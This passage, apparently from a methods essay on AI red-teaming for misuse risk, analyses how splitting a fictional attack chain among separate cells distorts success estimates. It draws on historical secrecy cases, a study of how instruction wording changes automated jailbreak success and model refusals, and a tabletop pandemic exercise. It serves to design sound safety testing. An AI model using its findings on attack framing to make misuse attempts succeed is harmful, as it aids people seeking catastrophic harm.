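Suppose the fictional plan has three stages. A biology cell specifies what to buy, a cybersecurity cell gets the order through system Y, and a finance cell works out how to delay the payment review. Staff write 20 versions of the scenario and give every version to every cell. The biology cell succeeds on 12 versions, the cybersecurity cell on 10 and the finance cell on 14, so the success rates are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7.

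It is tempting to multiply them:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

This is the success rate for the whole chain only if the stages are independent, so that success at one stage says nothing about success at another. The three rates alone don't show whether that is true. The chain can't succeed more often than its weakest stage, so the upper limit is 0.5. The lower limit comes from the failures. The cells failed 8, 10 and 6 times, which makes 24 failures across 20 versions, enough for every version to include at least one. The rate for the whole chain could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.5. In general,

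max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2) ≤ P(all three succeed) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃)

where each p is the success rate at one stage.

Independence is a poor assumption if some versions are easy for every cell. Suppose the cells succeed at rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 on ten easy versions, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on ten hard ones. Their average rates are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, so independence would give the whole chain a success rate of 0.21. The chain would actually succeed at a rate of 0.72 on the easy versions and 0.024 on the hard ones, or about 0.37 overall. The overall rate can also be lower than 0.21 if whatever helps the biology cell makes the order harder to place. For example, if the rates are 0.9 for biology and 0.2 for ordering on half the versions, 0.3 and 0.8 on the other half, and 0.7 for finance throughout, the chain succeeds at a rate of about 0.15.

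Staff can avoid some of this guesswork by recording which versions each cell solved, not just how many. If all three cells solved the same seven versions, the observed rate is 0.35.

Even that figure relies on the further assumption that each cell would succeed as often with another cell's real output as with the standard inputs. The cybersecurity cell worked from a clear, complete order form written by staff, but a real biology cell might pass on a vague list with two mistakes. If real inputs cut the cybersecurity and finance cells' success rates to 0.3 and 0.5, the product falls to 0.09. Real inputs could also raise the rates, because a colleague who understands the next stage can adapt the work to suit it.

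Being able to retry matters just as much. If every cell may make a second, independent attempt after a failure, the success rates rise to 0.84, 0.75 and 0.91.

| What staff know or assume | Success rate for the whole chain |
|---|---|
| Only the three rates | 0 to 0.5 |
| The stages are independent | 0.21 |
| Half the versions are easy for everyone | 0.37 |
| What helps the first stage hinders the second | 0.15 |
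| The stages are independent, but real inputs make the later ones harder | 0.09 |
| The stages are independent and every cell may try twice | 0.57 |

The last result is above the supposed upper limit of 0.5, because that limit also assumed that the rates wouldn't change.

Separate cells are most informative when their success rates are close to 0 or 1. If the rates were 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95, the whole chain would succeed at least 80% of the time, as long as real inputs didn't make any stage harder. If one stage almost never worked, the chain would almost never work either, unless real inputs or a change of plan made that stage easier. Establishing a very low rate takes many attempts, though, because a cell that succeeds once in 20 attempts could still have a true rate above 0.2.

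### The failed hostage rescue of 1980

In April 1980, the United States tried to rescue the hostages held at its embassy in Tehran. Eight helicopters left an aircraft carrier for a refuelling site in the Iranian desert, nearly 600 nautical miles away, where the commander needed at least six working helicopters. One crew abandoned its helicopter on the way, another turned back, and a third helicopter arrived with a failed hydraulic pump. With only five left, the commander called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft and eight crew members died.

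Six senior officers led by Admiral James Holloway then reviewed the operation. The public version of their findings, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), concluded that the planners had strictly compartmentalised the work, giving each part of the force only the portions of the plan they thought it needed. The reviewers thought this hindered training in the early stages.

The clearest example is that the mission's helicopter pilots flew into suspended dust without having heard of the hazard. The mission's forecasters had identified it, and the plan's weather annex included a table of how often it occurred in each place and month. But the forecasters and pilots exchanged weather information only through an intelligence officer, so the pilots couldn't question the forecasters or explain what they needed to know.

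The pilot who turned back had lost several instruments. He was about 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from the refuelling site. The crew of the leading transport aircraft knew that the weather there was good, but nobody told him, because the planners had restricted radio traffic to preserve secrecy. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known, and his helicopter would have been the sixth.

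The force had also never rehearsed the whole operation together. Its units practised every segment of the plan, and two transport aircraft and four helicopters tested the desert refuelling about ten days before the mission. On the night of the mission, more aircraft were on the ground than in the test, it was dark and noisy, and some helicopter pilots didn't recognise the people giving them orders. The reviewers thought a full rehearsal would probably have exposed such weaknesses. To preserve secrecy, the planners had also decided against having an outside panel review the plan, so they largely reviewed it themselves.

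This is good evidence that a team can test every segment of a plan and still miss faults in how the segments fit together, but weaker evidence that secrecy caused the failure. The officers agreed unanimously that no single action had caused it and that none of their alternatives could have guaranteed success. They called the amount of secrecy their most controversial issue, but acknowledged that the mission depended on surprise and that the security measures had preserved it. They also criticised the improvised organisation. William Odom of the National Security Council staff emphasised the planners in his memo *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*. He wrote that, unless the report was inaccurate, it led to "devastating conclusions" about the Joint Chiefs' ability to plan such operations.

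Nobody ran the same mission with open planning for comparison, and a helicopter raid is very different from an AI exercise, so the case can't show how many findings an exercise would miss because of a partition. It does suggest that a controller who doesn't understand both fields may leave the fact that matters out of a control-group message.

### Oak Ridge and the Los Alamos computing group

In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls two occasions when secrecy hindered wartime work on the atomic bomb.

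The first was at Oak Ridge, where workers at a plant were learning to purify uranium. Most of them didn't know what the uranium was for, and the Army wanted to keep it that way. The Army saw no danger because it knew the plant would never hold enough purified material at once to make a bomb. But scientists at Los Alamos knew that a far smaller amount could start a lethal reaction in water. Emilio Segrè, who had insisted on visiting to sort out some faulty measurements, saw workers moving a tank of solution. When he asked, they said they would handle the purified material the same way.

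This was the reverse of an aggregation hazard. To stay safe, people needed to combine two facts, how the plant stored its solutions and how the material behaved in water, but compartmentalization kept those facts apart. Even Segrè's visit revealed only part of the problem. He noticed a large number of boxes in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall, which Feynman found later.

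Feynman's escort told him to give the plant safety rules without explaining how neutrons work. He replied that people couldn't follow such rules unless they understood them. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and let him explain. The plant's engineers then began making their own calculations and redesigning the plant.

In the second case, a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. Feynman took over the group and got permission to tell them what the work was for. They then finished nine problems in three months, a ninefold increase in monthly output. According to Feynman, "all that had to be done was to tell them what it was", and the soldiers then invented better methods, worked at night and no longer needed supervision.

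Feynman's own account suggests other causes. The previous supervisor was so fascinated by the machines that he stopped supervising anybody. The group also learned to run two or three problems at a time. If running three at once tripled its output, everything else, including the new supervisor, accounts for only a threefold gain. Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes its historian Nic Lewis as saying that the mathematician Naomi Livesay programmed the machines and led their operators, so Feynman's version may leave out some of her contribution. Templeton, who works at the laboratory's research centre, writes that the time for each calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks. That is more than a fourfold improvement, but in time per calculation rather than monthly output.

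Feynman told these stories years later, to entertain. There was no comparison group that had a good supervisor but wasn't told what the work was for. The soldiers were also doing calculations, not looking for ways to attack something. Still, Feynman could explain what their numbers meant without giving them the whole bomb design. Exercise staff could likewise tell each cell what decision its work will inform and what a useful result would look like, while keeping the hazardous combinations secret.

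### How much the wording of a brief matters

Restricting a brief also changes its wording, and wording alone can affect results. Michael Feffer, who led the earlier review of six red-teaming exercises, studied this with a different group in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). They reviewed 228 examples of AI red-teaming, 38 done by people and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, how specifically they named a risk, and whether they gave examples.

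They then ran an experiment with AI models in place of human red-teamers. They took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three types of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version, and they tried every prompt on five target models, for 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the answers, of which 20,812 were usable.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
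|---|---|
| Risk described broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The overall figures for detail combine types of harm that showed different patterns. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, success fell steadily as instructions became more specific, but for psychological harm it fell and then rose to its highest level. Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target, and found the same main patterns.

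An organiser of separate cells would probably cut examples from restricted briefs, because examples can reveal the plan, and add strict definitions to keep each cell within its own field. In these results, both choices were associated with fewer successful attacks, and the success rate was about a third lower without examples.

But the experiment didn't test either choice directly. The researchers chose the type of harm and the level of detail, but whether the instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so some other difference between the originals could explain the result. The measured features of the instructions also explained only about 6% of the variation in the statistical model, and adding the type of harm, the original instructions and the target model raised this to about 10%.

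The study is even less useful for estimating how much realism a partition removes. No people took part, and every attacking model had the whole task, with no facts withheld, no plan split into stages and no work passed between groups. Part of the effect of detail arose because target models refused requests when the prompt named a severe harm, and human specialists won't react to a specific brief in the same way.

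If one cell's brief has examples and another's doesn't, staff can't tell whether a difference in success rates comes from the fields, the model or the briefs. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise can't show that a harm is absent if nobody was asked to look for it. They recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them along the thirteen dimensions if the exact text could help someone cause harm. For a joint exercise, staff could state each brief's length and whether it contained examples, without printing the examples or the fields they connect.

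### Ways to restore some realism

Staff can restore different parts of a real attack in different ways. The comparison here is a working judgement, not documented AI practice.

| Remedy | What it restores | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Discovery, handovers, time pressure and freedom to change the plan | Proof that the real task is equally hard |
| Fictional setting | A whole story that people can discuss | Facts that participants or the model could find for themselves |
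| Control-group handovers | Some of the faults in another cell's work | Direct questions, and normal speed |
| Outcomes supplied by experts | Surprises and setbacks | Any test of whether the experts are right |
| Small authorised group | The whole real chain | Enough different people and attempts |

A harmless surrogate is the only remedy that lets a large mixed group attempt a whole chain without producing a dangerous plan. Experts at a workshop in Paris called for "safe proxy environments" of this kind to study how people might misuse AI (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025, *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*). Their call is not evidence that a surrogate can predict results on the real task.

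Staff can check the difficulty one stage at a time. If separate cells succeed at rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 on the real stages, staff can look for harmless stages with similar success rates for similar cells. They then give the complete harmless chain to mixed groups. If success at each stage were independent, the chain's success rate would be 0.21, and about four of 20 groups would finish it. If seven finished, that would suggest that working together helps, although seven or more would finish about 11% of the time even if the true rate were 0.21.

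A harmless surrogate chain may have the same stages as the real one but different connections between them. It may lack a link like L, or have one that is easier to notice. The AI model may also answer questions in the surrogate when it would refuse the equivalent questions in the real case. Staff can test refusals separately within each field, but the surrogate should not be the only evidence for a claim that the model is safe.

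A fictional setting is easier to prepare, because staff only have to invent the companies, places and systems. It protects real banks and suppliers, and it makes leaks easier to trace, because nobody could have learned the invented details elsewhere. But because the details are invented, the exercise can't show whether the model already knows the relevant facts. Invented names also don't hide a relationship that holds in the real world.

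Control-group handovers let one cell work with another's real output after staff have checked it. Tidying that output would remove the problem the handover is meant to test, so staff should remove only what would complete a hazardous combination, record every change and let the receiving cell ask questions. They can stop the clock while they check a message so that the delay isn't mistaken for difficulty in the attack. Even so, participants who get a two-hour break at every handover are under less pressure than a group that has to keep going.

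Experts can also supply the result of a stage that nobody should attempt. They might tell the finance cell that the goods arrive after six days with a quarter of the order missing, without explaining how anybody ordered them. The cell then has to cope with a realistic setback, but staff learn nothing about the ordering stage, because the experts chose its result. Experts can also be wrong, as they were about one of the laboratory tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, so staff can run the later stage with both an optimistic and a pessimistic outcome. If the two runs lead to different conclusions, the conclusion depends on the experts' guess.

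Finally, a few people who already have permission to know the complete plan can work through the whole chain. They can talk freely, change their minds and discover that one stage ruins another. If they succeed, that is strong evidence of danger. Their main weakness is that they are so few. If such a group would succeed 37% of the time, a single attempt would fail 63% of the time and three independent groups would all fail about one time in four, so one group's failure is only weak evidence of safety.

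Hidden-profile research shows that people in one room often fail to share what only they know, so even an undivided group is an imperfect benchmark. To measure how much separation hurts performance, staff need to compare separate cells with mixed groups on the same harmless task, using the same wording and total working time. Suppose eight of ten mixed groups solve it, but only three of ten sets of separate cells do. If the two arrangements were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 7% of the time. AI agents could repeat the comparison hundreds of times at little cost, though the results might not apply to people.

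### Discussing an attack that somebody else designed

Designers can also assemble the attack themselves and ask participants what they would do about it. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such exercise, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Fourteen senior figures from AI, biotechnology, security and public health discussed a pandemic that began in a fictional country.

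The exercise had three parts, called moves. In the first, participants learned of an outbreak that showed signs of genetic engineering. In the second, set four weeks later, investigators identified an extremist group that had posed as a biotechnology company and used AI design tools. The third was set a year after that, when more than 60 million people had died. Participants acted as an international commission and judged possible safeguards by how well they would work, how feasible they were and how much they would hold back useful science.

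This arrangement allowed people from very different fields to talk openly together, because none of them had to invent the attack. They found connections useful to defenders. For example, they suggested looking for warning signs in laboratory supply chains, digital communications and financial transactions, a combination that biologists alone might have missed. Of the specific policies they compared, they thought checking who may use powerful biological design tools was the most promising, and restricting the data that developers use to train those tools was the least.

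The exercise couldn't test whether a group would have found the plan, because the designers had already chosen the attackers' skills, cover story and types of tools. Participants called the scenario plausible, but they were judging a complete story, and people often find an event more likely once someone has explained how it could happen. The death toll wasn't a finding either, because it came from a disease model in which the designers decided, for example, that no vaccine would arrive until day 400.

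Participants also disagreed about how much AI would help. Several argued that attackers would still need equipment, materials and practical skill. Because the exercise was a discussion, nobody could settle this by trying a stage and seeing whether they failed. Severance and colleagues say that the final recommendations are their own and don't necessarily represent the participants' views.

This format could be very useful to an organiser who has to choose between safeguards, but it can't measure how much a model adds to an attacker's chances, because the exercise has no attempts to count. Someone also has to write the attack, so the hazard moves from the participants to the designers. The designers can reduce it by leaving out technical steps that the discussion doesn't need.

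### Choosing an arrangement and stating what it missed

The least restrictive arrangement is the one that preserves the most of what the decision needs, even if it has more rules. For example, three authorised people in a locked room can test the whole chain, though they may have less privacy than six people split into two cells. The following procedure is a working proposal.

1. Write down the decision and the result that would change it.
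2. Decide whether it depends on discovery, handovers, time pressure or freedom to change the plan.
3. Set the highest acceptable chance that a complete plan reaches someone without permission to know it. The person who sets it should not be responsible for launching the model.
4. List the possible arrangements, starting with the one that loses least of what the decision needs, and estimate the hazard of each.
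5. Choose the first arrangement below the limit. Add remedies for its remaining losses, then estimate the hazard again.
6. Try the arrangement on a harmless task before using it on the real one.
7. State the lost coverage beside the result.

Suppose the fictional developer will delay its model if a small group with access could complete the whole chain more than one time in ten. Separate cells have completed their parts of the chain at rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The rate for the whole chain could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, which is too wide a range to show whether it exceeds the developer's limit. More attempts by the same separate cells wouldn't help much.

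The developer therefore needs to test the whole chain. Staff estimate a 20% chance that the plan would leak from an open room of outside specialists, 3% from a group of three authorised people and 1% from separate cells. These figures are guesses, so a colleague should challenge them. If the developer will accept at most a 5% chance, it should choose the three authorised people. Because only three people would attempt the real chain, it could also run a surrogate exercise with several larger groups.

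If the highest acceptable chance were 0.5%, none of these arrangements would qualify. The developer could still run the surrogate, or ask experts to discuss an attack with the sensitive steps removed. But it shouldn't treat the missing test as a good result. If it can't safely find out whether the chain works, it may have to assume so when choosing safeguards.

The statement of lost coverage should appear next to the headline result, since readers often repeat a result without the cautions that came with it. For the separate cells, it might look like this in the restricted report:

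| Part of the statement | Wording |
|---|---|
| Result | The cells completed their own stages in 12, 10 and 14 of 20 versions. |
| Conditions | Every cell started from a standard input and had one day. No cell could change another's plan. |
| Not tested | Discovery of links between fields, use of another cell's real output, and the whole chain under a shared deadline. |
| Possible range | If real inputs would not change the rates, the whole chain could succeed in 0% to 50% of versions. |
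| Use in the decision | These results do not support a claim that the model is safe to release. |

The possible range does not include sampling error. With 20 versions, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 0.5 runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, so the true upper limit might be higher than 50%. Staff who use mixed cells should also report how many permitted combinations they kept, such as 13 of 25 pairs, and explain that this is a count of opportunities for discovery, not of discoveries participants would have made.

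A public version can keep the same rows but must not name the stages or describe the untested links, because doing so could reveal the plan. It could state that specialists worked separately, that nobody tested a complete attack, and that the results therefore can't rule one out.
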